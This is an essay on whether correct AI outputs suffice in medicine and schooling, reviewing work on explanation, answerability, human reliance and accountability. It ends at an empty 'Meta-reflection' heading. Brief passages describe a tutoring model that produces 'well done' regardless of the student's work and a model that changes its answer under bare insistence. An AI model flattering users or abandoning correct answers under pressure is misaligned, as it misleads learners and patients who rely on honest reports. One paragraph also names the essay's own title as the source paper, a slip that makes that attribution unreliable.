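# Responsible AI in Healthcare and Education: Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough

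## What it means to call an AI system responsible

"Responsible AI" usually refers to the effort to build and use artificial intelligence in ways that someone can justify and answer for. The effort matters a good deal in hospitals and schools, where what a computer tells patients or pupils can change their lives. Engineering does not settle whether a correct answer is all that anyone owes them. Some philosophers think it roughly is, often because they accept reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Many others disagree.

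Suppose a program correctly flags early pancreatic cancer on a woman's abdominal scan. Her doctor can see nothing unusual on the scan, but he recommends a major operation. When she asks why he believes she has cancer, he can tell her only that the program flagged it and that its record is good.

Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy types a quadratic equation into a chatbot, copies out the correct solution and hands it in. In a test the following week, he cannot start on a similar one. The teacher set the exercise to teach him the method, not to get the value of x, and he still hasn't learned it. Similarly, the woman has a correct diagnosis, but she has little to weigh before she agrees to surgery apart from the system's track record.

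### Who or what is responsible

Someone might complain that the hospital and the school used AI irresponsibly, that the chatbot gave the boy an irresponsible reply, or even that the chatbot itself was irresponsible. These are different complaints, and one can be justified when another is not.

Any machine can be responsible for something in the weak sense of causing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a car's breaking down, though nobody blames the gasket. The entry's other uses of the word apply to people and groups: being the kind of creature that others can hold responsible at all, being to blame for a past action, having duties to attend to, and having the virtue of taking those duties seriously. The dispute over AI is about how many of these uses apply to software.

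Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, argues in *The role and challenges of education for responsible AI* (2021) that only the people and organisations that create, develop or use a system can be responsible. In her view, AI ethics gives them more responsibility, including for the decision to use AI in a given setting at all. In the boy's case, the question is therefore why a company offered, and a school tolerated, a tool that hands over finished homework. Reliable results alone do not meet that responsibility. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dignum says responsibility also covers how people design a system, why they design it and who takes part. In *From Responsible AI to Custodianship of AI* (2025), she objects that "responsible AI" has become shorthand for checklists and branding and proposes "custodianship" instead, but she still holds that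 responsibility is "always human, relational, and situated".

Dignum requires "the system" to explain and justify its decisions to users. This does not mean the machine itself must answer, because her "system" includes the people, organisations and procedures around the software. A doctor could give the explanation, but he could not make up a plausible story afterwards, because she also requires the explanation to come from the mechanisms that made the decision.

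Much of the technical literature uses "responsible" loosely to describe the conduct of software, meaning how it produces outputs and handles people's data. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024) analysed 254 papers from 2020 and 2021 and found only 5 that explicitly set out what "responsible" AI involves. The low count is less surprising given that they searched for words such as ethics, trust and privacy, and not for "responsible". Their own definition requires automated decisions to be fair, unbiased, lawful, explainable to users and protective of their privacy. An inspector could check most of these requirements without deciding whether software has a mind. But the definition also asks for decision-making "with good intentions", which goes beyond conduct because only an agent could have intentions.

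A few philosophers openly defend the view that AI systems could be responsible agents. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an AI system could be a fitting target of praise and blame if it had strong enough commitments to the relevant norms, and that researchers could test for such commitments by observing its behaviour. Always behaving correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for commitment, because a person can break a norm while remaining committed to it, and a device can conform to a norm without any commitment. He does not think today's systems meet this standard, and describes them as powerful and goal-directed but not clearly competent enough to participate fully in human practices of holding one another to norms.

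An AI program's behavior doesn't always reflect how careful the institution using it is. For example, a careless school can buy a tutoring program that behaves well, and a careful hospital can run a program that gives bad advice. Neither case affects whether the program is an agent.

### Answering for a decision

The woman's doctor cannot answer for the diagnosis. To be answerable is to be open to the demand to give one's reasons for what one did or said. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, describes answering for an action or an attitude as giving reasons that at least purport to justify it. Those reasons may turn out to be bad, and an answerable doctor can be mistaken, but he gives the patient reasons that she or a second doctor can dispute.

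The reasons also have to justify the answer, rather than only describe what caused it. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, points out that "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for causes, because a person's height doesn't reflect a judgement they could defend. Many explanations of software also give only causes. An engineer with enough time could list every multiplication that led to the word "cancer" on the screen, but even that complete causal account wouldn't give the woman a reason to have the operation.

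Accountability means being liable to blame, sanction or a duty of repair for what one did. It often accompanies answerability, but either can occur without the other. A hospital can pay compensation for an injury that nobody there can explain, and a surgeon who fully explains a death may owe nothing for it. One part of accountability can also apply without another. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a customer slips and breaks a vase in a shop. We usually think he should pay something towards it, but we may also think he is not to blame.

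Philosophers disagree about whether answerability and accountability are separate kinds of responsibility. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that they are and adds a third, attributability, which covers whatever reveals a person's character. One of his examples is a mother who still cares for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. He says her care reveals her character, but there is no point in asking her to justify it. Smith, replying to him, doubts the example. A mother who gave the child up at birth would presumably not feel the same, so the care seems to rest on reasons to do with their shared history. Smith concludes that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that accountability is just our name for it when someone has broken an obligation to another person. She admits that she sees no way to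 settle who is right about such cases.

The disagreement between Smith and Shoemaker matters little here, because neither view makes it easier to blame software. On Smith's view, a program that makes no evaluative judgements is no more open to moral blame than a person's height is. Shoemaker holds that accountability has more demanding conditions than answerability. Both views leave room for a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should answer for a harm but no one can fairly be made to.

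### Roles and high stakes

Some responsibilities come with a role and exist before anything goes wrong. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drugs and the patient for taking them correctly. People tend to judge what happened by who had which duty, which is why a captain has to answer for a shipwreck. A role also calls for judgement. The entry notes that we do not usually call an obedient child responsible, since the child does what he is told without working out for himself what he ought to do. A doctor who simply passes on a program's output may be failing to exercise judgement in the same way.

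These duties matter more as the stakes rise. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026), a proposal for how people and AI systems should reason together, describes high-stakes fields as those where the consequences of error are serious and the tolerance for ambiguity is low. Its examples include medicine, law and finance, but not schooling. Judging the stakes by the consequences of error is too narrow, because the diagnosis of pancreatic cancer contained no error. A better definition of a high-stakes setting is one where a wrong or badly made decision can seriously harm someone's health, opportunities or standing.

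Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, explains why "badly made" is included. Much of the philosophical writing on high-stakes AI deals with weapons and self-driving cars, where there may be no time for a person to step in and the machine has no prior relationship with anyone it might hit. A doctor usually has time, and she owes her patient a duty of care because she is that patient's doctor. Susienka argues that such a patient is entitled to what philosophers call recognition respect, the respect owed to people simply as moral agents. To give it, a human being has to make the decision her own, knowing what it will mean for that patient's life. Susienka thinks a patient whose insurer refuses a life-saving treatment deserves to have a person make that decision and tell them, even if every expert agrees with the refusal.

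She bases her case on what respect requires and does not try to show that patients would choose it. Some might well give up the conversation for slightly better odds of survival, and they would not obviously be wrong. Her argument is most convincing when patients don't have to make that trade, as when a doctor could have both used the program and made up her own mind.

Susienka writes about doctors, judges and citizens, but much of what she says seems to apply to teachers too. A teacher is responsible for particular children, who mostly did not choose to be there and who cannot easily notice what they are failing to learn. The stakes in a classroom usually build up slowly. A year of copied worksheets can leave a pupil unable to take the next course, even though copying one does no harm. Some single decisions also have high stakes, such as a final grade, a place in a lower set or an accusation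 of cheating.

### What the systems do, and why they are hard to inspect

In clinics in 2026, AI systems mostly predict and advise. Prediction software uses scans or records to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease or soon get worse. Chatbots answer doctors' questions about drugs and treatments. Patients also ask chatbots about symptoms, often at home with no clinician involved. In schools, tutoring programs set problems and give hints, other software grades essays or drafts comments on them, and some systems predict which pupils are likely to fail or drop out. Pupils also use general-purpose chatbots, whether or not the school has a policy on them.

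It matters who receives the output. A nurse who receives a warning already has duties to the patient, while a chatbot's reply at midnight goes to someone without such duties. Even accurate record-keeping can disturb a relationship. Dignum describes Magister, a tracking system that most Dutch secondary schools used at the time of her article. Parents often learned from it whether their child had passed a test before the child knew. In one study, 70 per cent of parents thought their child did not mind the school passing on such information, but this figure measures what parents believed, not how the children felt.

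Many of the newer products run on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it has a full reply. To make such a model, developers start with billions of adjustable numbers and keep changing them until the predictions fit an enormous body of writing. They then adjust the numbers further to make helpful replies more likely. If the model's replies fit the rule that fever with a stiff neck may mean meningitis, that is because of how all those numbers work together, since nobody typed the rule in.

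That is why such systems are opaque, meaning that nobody can explain their outputs by inspecting how they computed them. Opacity is different from secrecy, since a company can keep even a simple formula secret. A hospital that has every number inside a language model on its own computers may still understand little about why the model produces a given output. Many programs that read medical scans are opaque for the same reason, as they too consist of numbers set during training.

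Researchers have tried to get around this by looking for a model's "beliefs". One method trains a small program, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal numbers whether the model treats a statement as true. Fleig-Goldstein cites 2024 work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that probes could fail when the researchers merely negated the statement. Another method takes the probability that the model will assent to a sentence as its degree of belief. This works only if the model is geared solely toward truth. A tutoring program tuned to be encouraging may be very likely to produce "well done" for reasons that have little to do with the student's algebra. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that identifying a model's beliefs from its internal workings will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. The failures he cites are real, but they concern particular methods as of 2024, so his forecast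 is much less secure than the findings.

### Self-checking, explanation and adjustment

People who think accuracy is not enough tend to ask for some mixture of self-checking, explanation and adjustment. Self-checking means that a system estimates whether its own answer is right and acts on that estimate, for example by passing a doubtful scan to a radiologist. Explanation means giving a person the reasons for an output or decision in a form they can assess. Adjustment means changing an answer, a recommendation or the system itself in response to reasons, needs or errors, for example when an AI tutor switches from giving solutions to giving hints.

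Scholars disagree about whether these duties belong to the system or to the people around it. Dignum holds that only people can have them, however much of the work the software does, so if a program fails to flag a doubtful scan, the people who built it, bought it or relied on it have failed. Fleig-Goldstein wants engineers to build systems that monitor their own limits and change strategy when those limits change, and he thinks a system that did this well enough could be accountable in its own right. He regards a system that falls short as incompetent, not guilty, and says that humans must then do the monitoring. Both would therefore hold the same people responsible for the programs now in clinics and classrooms. They disagree about systems that could monitor themselves well enough to be accountable, which nobody has yet shown to exist.

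## The argument that accuracy is enough, and the objections to it

The doctor who could tell his patient only that a program had flagged cancer, and that its record was good, has defenders. They think he gave her the most important thing a doctor can give, a diagnosis that is very likely to be right. If a fuller answer would have meant using a worse program, they think she is better off without it. Their argument has four premises:

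- We owe people the best outcomes we can get for them.
- The more accurate system gives better outcomes.
- Medicine already relies on treatments and judgements that nobody can explain.
- The most accurate systems are often opaque, so a hospital that insists on explanation will sometimes have to use a less accurate one.

If all of this is true, insisting on explanation will sometimes harm patients.

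The argument doesn't apply as easily to schools. The boy with the quadratic equation got an accurate answer but a bad outcome. The argument fits programs that grade essays or predict who will drop out much better than it fits tutors and chatbots.

### The case for accuracy

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the medical version of the argument in 2019. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that professionals, including doctors, routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue actuarial methods, which work from statistics about past cases.

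Doctors also rely on many treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies moods. Doctors were right to use these drugs because patients got better. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls the corresponding position on AI the Validation View. It holds that a clinician is justified in using a system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability tests we set for drugs and medical devices.

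A plausible explanation can do harm. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by cutting away far more than the tumour, on the theory that this would stop the disease returning. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) quotes London's conclusion that patients suffer when people value explanations above careful testing.

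Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque program. They defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a computer's output if a reliable process produced it. They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their view, hospital staff are justified in trusting the dose it gives because the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

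"Reliable" here means more than scoring well on a test. Durán and Jongsma ask whether developers have checked the program against known solutions and experimental data, whether its results reflect something real or just a quirk of the model, how well earlier implementations have worked, and what experts think of it. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) sorts such evidence into three types: technical performance, fit with the relevant science, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. Inspecting the program's inner workings may add to the evidence, but Durán and Jongsma don't think trust requires it.

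Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues more generally that the purposes for which people want explanations can be served just as well in other ways. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes her argument for three of these purposes. If people want to be justified in believing an output, she argues, a reliable process is enough. If they want to catch discrimination, they can compare how the system treats different groups, and engineers can correct a bias without knowing where in the program it came from. If they need to reconcile the program's answer with a human expert's, they only need to know which features the program considered.

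Buijsman treats all three positions as arguments about outcomes, though he admits that none is framed quite that way. This description fits London's position best, because he appeals to a doctor's duty to prevent harm. Durán and Jongsma make a claim about what a doctor may believe, and they say that a justified belief is "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on it. A hospital would be misreading them if it cited them as permission to act on whatever a reliable program recommended.

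### Does explanation cost accuracy?

The argument depends on a real conflict between accuracy and explanation. If a program that people could inspect were equally accurate, a hospital would lose nothing by choosing it. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that looked for a trade-off and found no clear one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges developers to build models that people can understand from the start. According to Theunissen and Browning, she holds that any opaque system could in principle be replaced by an interpretable one. They also report London's reply that interpretable models often take far longer to train.

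Neither side has shown that its view holds everywhere. Holm still counts deep neural networks, the opaque programs that read many medical scans, among the most accurate systems. But a hospital choosing a program to estimate risk from a dozen entries in a patient's record may face no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. London's argument therefore has to be made case by case, and a company that sells an opaque program should have to show that it is more accurate than the best interpretable one.

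### Right answers for the wrong reasons

People have long doubted that being right is enough. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will guide travellers there as well as a man who knows the way, and asks why anyone should prize knowledge more. He answers that true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which were supposed to run away unless tied down. A person ties an opinion down by working out why it is true.

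A reliabilist can accept most of this and say that a good track record is what separates knowledge from a lucky guess. If a doctor diagnoses cancer by tossing a coin and happens to be right, her next toss is no more likely to be right than before. If a reliable program makes the same diagnosis, its next result will probably be right too. Durán and Jongsma define their position by comparing the next results of a reliable system with those of a process that got its first results right by luck.

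This deals with pure luck, but less easily with a program that is right most of the time because it relies on the wrong features. Durán's example is a program that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions, and the program sorted roughly 95 per cent correctly. To check that it wasn't just memorising the pictures, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. By the usual technical standards, the program had performed well.

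Durán nevertheless calls the program unreliable. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted science connects it with the distance between a person's eyes. The program's output therefore did not justify Wu and Zhang in believing that anyone was a criminal, however well the program sorted photographs.

Someone who cared only about accuracy could also reject the program, on the simpler ground that a program can be accurate in a test and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. About four in ten of the people in the photographs were criminals by Wu and Zhang's definition. But suppose police used the program on 10,000 people, of whom only 100 were criminals, and it misjudged 5 per cent of each group. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so more than four in five of those flagged would be innocent.

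But Durán would still object if the program had been right about nearly everyone it flagged, because no relevant science supports it. His notion of reliability therefore requires more than a high rate of true answers, so "accuracy is enough" is no longer a fair summary of the view. The added requirement starts to look like a demand for reasons, though the reasons needn't come from inside the program, since experts can judge whether faces are any guide to crime without knowing how the program uses them.

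Durán's requirement is also hard to reconcile with London's argument, which defends opaque systems because medical science has so many gaps. If a program had to fit existing science before anyone could trust it, doctors might have to ignore an accurate program that had found a previously unnoticed sign of disease. It seems better to treat a poor fit as a reason for more testing, and to require a great deal of testing when the result would label people as criminals.

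Features that predict well in one place can also fail in another. Google trained a program to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on sharp, well-lit and centred photographs, and it was about 90 per cent accurate. Theunissen and Browning report that when nurses used it, many of their photographs were blurred, dim or off-centre, and the program did much worse or couldn't read them at all. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had similar trouble abroad. Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. A mismatch doesn't prove that the program was wrong, but it would be rash to assume that it was as accurate in those countries as in the United States.

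A defender of accuracy can correctly say that these systems weren't accurate where accuracy mattered. More testing in ordinary clinics would have revealed the problem without anyone having to explain the outputs. So the woman with suspected pancreatic cancer should ask where the program achieved its good results and on what kind of patients.

### An accurate system and a worse decision

Even when a program stays accurate in the clinic, a doctor usually sees its output and then decides what to do. Buijsman bases his main objection on this. He grants, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, but argues that a more accurate system often fails to improve them because people use it badly. A hospital needs appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

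Most of the evidence comes from experiments between 2019 and 2024. Buijsman reports that Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate, and could then change their answer. They earned extra money for each correct answer. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without the advice and 53.9 per cent with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

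Those figures are hard to reconcile. If people who were right 55.5 per cent of the time had switched to the advice in a random 28 per cent of their disagreements, their score should have risen to about 64 per cent. Either they switched mainly when the advice was wrong, or the two scores don't come from the same people before and after. It is safer to conclude that people ignored a lot of good advice.

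Dell'Acqua (2022) found the opposite problem when he had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking the system's advice. Experience helped recruiters with the weaker system but hurt those with the better one, because experienced recruiters were more inclined to depart from that advice.

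Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't seem to help much. Yin and colleagues (2019) found that people agreed with a system 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found that people making risky financial choices followed advice too much simply because they knew it came from an AI, even when it contradicted their own judgement.

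In a larger experiment, Candelon and colleagues (2023) gave 758 consultants business tasks and let some of them use OpenAI's GPT-4. Those who used it did 40 per cent better than the others at inventing products, which the model did well, but 23 per cent worse at solving a business problem for which it lacked some of the context. A short training session seems to have backfired, since trained users did 29 per cent worse on that problem and untrained users 16 per cent worse.

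These studies did not test doctors with patients. Most participants in such experiments are laypeople with little at stake, and GPT-4 is an old model by 2026, so the business problem it got wrong is a poor guide to the errors current systems make. Dell'Acqua's finding may be more relevant to current systems because it concerns what people do when a system is usually right, and better systems would give them more reason to stop checking.

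*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). The meta-analysis found that people working with AI often did better than people working alone. But on average, a person and an AI together did no better than the better of the two alone, and on prediction tasks they did worse.

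That helps Buijsman less than it might seem, because if people with AI usually do better than people without it, a hospital that cares about outcomes has a reason to adopt the system. If doctor and system together do worse than the system alone, the hospital may even have a reason to remove the doctor. Buijsman replies that this is unlikely in high-risk settings, where laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight. He is probably right, but a legal requirement doesn't show that outcomes are better with a human in charge. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against letting opaque systems act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

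Reliabilists have a better reply, which is to assess the doctor and the program together. Ferrario and colleagues argue that a patient is justified in accepting a joint prediction if the whole process that produced it, including the doctor's part in it, is reliable for that task. One sign of this is complementarity, which they define by comparing errors on a set of past cases. If L stands for the total error, a doctor and a program achieve complementarity when

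L(together) < min{L(doctor alone), L(program alone)}.

If the doctor would misdiagnose 20 patients in 100 and the program 14, they must get fewer than 14 wrong together.

Ferrario and colleagues treat complementarity, where a doctor and a program perform better together than either does alone, as evidence of reliability and not as a definition of it. An incompetent doctor and a poor program can be complementary if they make slightly fewer errors together. No doctor can be complementary with a perfect program, since nobody can improve on zero errors, yet a doctor who simply followed such a program would be reliable. Good average results can also hide bad ones for a particular group of patients. And researchers can calculate complementarity only once they know the true diagnoses, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to believe the program about the patient in front of her.

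This answer to Buijsman seems right, but it would mean more work for hospitals. A hospital could no longer buy a program based on its accuracy score alone. It would have to measure how well its own staff did with the program, and measure again after an update or a change in how they worked. Grote similarly thinks, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, that opacity is a problem insofar as it undermines a program's performance on new patients or the decisions clinicians make with it.

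Buijsman adds that outcomes depend on how well an institution corrects its mistakes over time. Suppose a health insurer wrongly rejects a claim. A customer who knows the reasoning can show where it went wrong, and the insurer can stop repeating the error. If all anyone knows is that an opaque system produced a low score, the customer can correct a wrong date of birth but can't dispute the reasoning. Buijsman admits that the hope that knowing the reasoning leads to better fixes may be partly "wishful thinking", because engineers who know why a neural network failed often have few ways to fix it other than retraining it on different data.

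### When "correct" has no single meaning

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so measuring it requires correct answers to compare with. Many medical questions have them, such as whether a lump is cancer, which a biopsy can usually settle. But no test can establish which treatment a patient ought to have.

Holm describes a patient called Hannah, who might reject a treatment because of her religion or because it would stop her doing something that matters greatly to her. Holm concludes that even if a program predicted the effects of every treatment perfectly, its output couldn't settle which one is best for a patient like her.

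Doctors can disagree even when they have the same value in mind. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms for the same reason, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both responses may be reasonable even if the program is right about the risk.

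In other cases, a prediction correctly answers one question but is badly wrong as an answer to another. Theunissen and Browning discuss a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. This alarmed the doctors, who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The network's predictions were therefore correct as long as doctors kept treating patients this way. But if doctors had used the predictions to decide who could safely go home, asthmatic patients might have died, and the predictions would no longer have been true.

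Schools face the same difficulty when they act on a forecast. If a program predicts that a girl will drop out and her teachers then help her stay, the prediction turns out false even though the program served its purpose. If they give up on her instead, she may drop out, which would improve the program's accuracy. Buijsman makes this point about AI in social settings generally, where an output often changes the situation it was meant to describe.

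A defender of accuracy can reply that people should define the question more carefully and use each program only for the task it has passed tests on. That would have prevented the confusion over asthma. But however accurate the programs are, somebody still has to decide whether the hospital should predict deaths under present care or deaths without treatment, and Hannah's doctor still has to find out what she cares about.

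### The charge of a double standard

Defenders of opaque systems often complain that critics hold machines to a standard that no human meets. A radiologist may sense that a scan looks wrong before she can say why, and the reason she gives afterwards may not be what led her to that judgment. Durán and Jongsma draw on Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that people's decisions can't be effectively inspected and that machines shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than people do. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors are already responsible for results from MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain.

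The charge succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of how a program computed its answer, because no surgeon could give such an account of her own brain and her patients don't ask for one. The charge is weaker against anyone who asks for the reasons for a decision, because patients already ask doctors for those. Buijsman accepts that people explain themselves imperfectly, but points out that others can still judge the reasons they offer. For example, a second radiologist can look at the shadow the first one pointed to and say it's only a blood vessel.

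The comparisons with drugs and scanners also have limits. Theunissen and Browning note that AI systems often give a diagnosis, which makes them more like a second opinion than a tool, and that they pick up statistical patterns regardless of their relevance. An MRI scanner, by contrast, produces a picture for a doctor to interpret. These differences are a reason to make trials of AI programs broader than trials of scanners, but they don't show that a hospital should reject a program that has done well in proper trials.

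Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better final results, even though people have trouble relying on it and correcting it, his argument from outcomes gives no reason to prefer a less accurate but explainable system. He expects better results to be hard to achieve when staff must either follow the output or openly overrule it. But that is a prediction about how people will behave, and a good trial in a particular hospital could prove it wrong. Anyone who still objected after such a trial would have to argue, as Susienka does about the patient whose insurer refuses treatment, that people are owed something besides the best result.

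## What a system would have to be able to do to be responsible itself

A hospital might owe a patient not only a good result but also an answer that somebody stands behind. When a doctor says "You have cancer", she invites the patient to rely on her word, and she has to explain how she knows if the patient asks. The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of language around this feature of speech. On his theory, anyone who asserts something commits herself to defending the claim if someone challenges it, and to withdrawing it if her defence fails.

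If Brandom is right, self-checking, explanation and adjustment belong together. A speaker who may have to defend a claim has good reason to check it first. She explains it by giving her reasons, and adjusts it if they turn out to be bad. A program that did only one of these things would not be doing what a speaker does. It might give good reasons for a diagnosis and then repeat the diagnosis after a doctor had refuted them.

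### Assertion and the testimony gap

Making a claim commits the speaker to more than the claim itself. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, illustrate this with several of Brandom's examples. Someone who says that an object is wholly copper should also accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is wholly aluminium. Some of these commitments are practical. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of leaving, doesn't grasp what he has said. Making a claim also involves other people. A man who considers himself good at chess has that standing only if players whose judgement he respects agree. Similarly, a speaker's word has authority only if he accepts that others may challenge it.

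Sparrow and Flenady, both philosophers at Monash University in Australia, apply the theory to machines:

1. To assert something is to perform an action for which the speaker is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's output gives nobody a reason for belief unless a human being vouches for it.

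"Responsible AI in Healthcare and Education: Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough" takes the claim that machines can't be responsible from a near-consensus in AI ethics, but it also argues for the claim itself. It argues that we can tell a wrongdoer's remorse from mere irritation at the consequences only because people have expressive faces and voices. If something looked like a filing cabinet, nobody could tell whether it felt remorse or irritation, or whether a punishment had made it suffer. The paper accepts that this is controversial. Readers who deny machine responsibility on other grounds can still accept the rest of the argument.

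The last step depends on Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot hasn't claimed anything, because it doesn't understand that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like these squawks. If they're right, the doctor who could say only that the program had flagged cancer was offering an excuse for her belief, not a justification.

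A person who vouches for a program doesn't have to explain how it works. Sparrow and Flenady say it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it perform reliably over time. That brings them closer than their conclusion suggests to defenders of opaque systems such as London, who would also let a doctor use an unexplained program with a good record. Sparrow and Flenady add that somebody has to answer for relying on it.

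"Responsible AI in Healthcare and Education" goes too far when it calls an output nobody vouches for "evidentially worthless". Brandom allows that when a parrot trained to respond to red things squawks, the squawk is evidence of something red. A reliable program's output is evidence of cancer in the same way, whether or not anyone has promised to defend it. The paper's argument works better as a claim about what happens when the output is disputed, since a program that only responds as the parrot does can't defend its output to a patient.

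It also can't show that machines are incapable of responsibility, because it assumes they are. In a footnote, Sparrow and Flenady say that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but can't stop when a light turns red. Self-driving cars do stop at red lights, so the inability to act is a limit of ChatGPT, not of machines in general. They could reply that nobody can hold the car responsible if it fails to stop, but that is the point in dispute.

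### Claims that a person can refuse

Perhaps an output could take the form of an answerable claim even if the machine can't answer for anything. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, starts from the American philosopher Stanley Cavell's distinction between knowing something and acknowledging it. Jülich argues that a correct output isn't enough in high-stakes domains, including health, and that the output must be presented as a claim that requires reasons and is open to refusal and revision.

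Jülich turns this into a rule for engineers by borrowing an idea from L. E. J. Brouwer, a Dutch mathematician who held that a mathematical statement has no truth value until someone has proved or refuted it. Under Jülich's rule, an AI system may assert or deny something in a high-stakes domain only if it can produce a certificate, meaning a bundle of evidence and checkable calculation that outsiders can inspect and challenge. Otherwise the system must return "Undetermined" and give the reason.

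He imagines a chatbot that people ask whether a government minister took bribes. The chatbot scores the evidence from 0 to 1, and public authorities have decided that it may assert corruption only at 0.7 or above. An ordinary system might come up with 0.73 from early press reports and say that the minister was probably corrupt. Jülich's system has to calculate a range within which the score must lie. If ℓ is the bottom of the range, u is the top and τ is the threshold, then it

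- asserts the claim if ℓ ≥ τ,
- denies it if u < τ,
- and returns "Undetermined" in every other case.

The early reports give a range of 0.42–0.81, which includes 0.7, so the chatbot neither asserts nor denies that the minister is corrupt. A congressional report then raises the range to 0.76–0.84, and the chatbot can assert that the minister is corrupt. If the courts had cleared the minister instead, the range might have been 0.12–0.29, and the chatbot could have denied it. At each stage, a citizen can see what the verdict depends on and what kind of evidence would change it.

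Jülich also gives a short proof that the third answer is unavoidable. A system that always answered yes or no, with a sound certificate each time, would be a method for deciding every case in its scope. For many realistic questions nobody has such a method, so a developer who insists on a yes or a no will get some verdicts without sound certificates.

The rule would be hard to apply to current language models. Jülich concedes that the ranges engineers can calculate for large models are often so wide that the system would abstain in many cases where an ordinary model would answer. A certificate shows only that an output meets a declared standard, and the standard or the training data may be bad. Groups that are poorly represented in the data could receive "Undetermined" more often than others and have to wait longer for help.

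Jülich says acknowledgement and answerability "remain human tasks", and he doesn't claim that a system following his rule would be a responsible agent. If he's right, engineers can build much of what people want from a responsible speaker without settling whether the machine is one.

### Responding to reasons

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that, roughly, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons, so that a good enough reason to act differently could have made a difference. Someone who hits a bystander during an epileptic seizure isn't to blame, because no reason could have stopped their arm from moving. Someone who lies deliberately, however, usually could have responded to a reason not to.

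This theory doesn't rule machines out merely because physical causes determine what they do, since Fischer and Ravizza think people can be responsible even if the same is true of them. But the theory is hard to apply. Fleig-Goldstein objects that nobody knows how to identify the mechanism in an AI system that produces a given action, or how to tell whether that mechanism is sensitive to reasons. Engineers work with causes, and it isn't clear which arrangement of causes would amount to responding to a reason.

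He finds a clue in the work of the biologist Michael Levin, who compares systems by the easiest reliable way to change their behaviour. Someone has to open up a clock to change what it does. A pigeon will change its behaviour for a reward, and a person will often change hers when she hears a good argument. People can often change what a language model does by reasoning with it, which would not work on a thermostat.

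A change in a model's output after a user objects doesn't by itself show that the model responds to reasons. If a user types "No, you're wrong" three times, the model may change its answer even though the user has given no argument. To show that a model responds to reasons, a researcher would have to find that good arguments change its answers and that bare insistence doesn't.

### Meta-reflection

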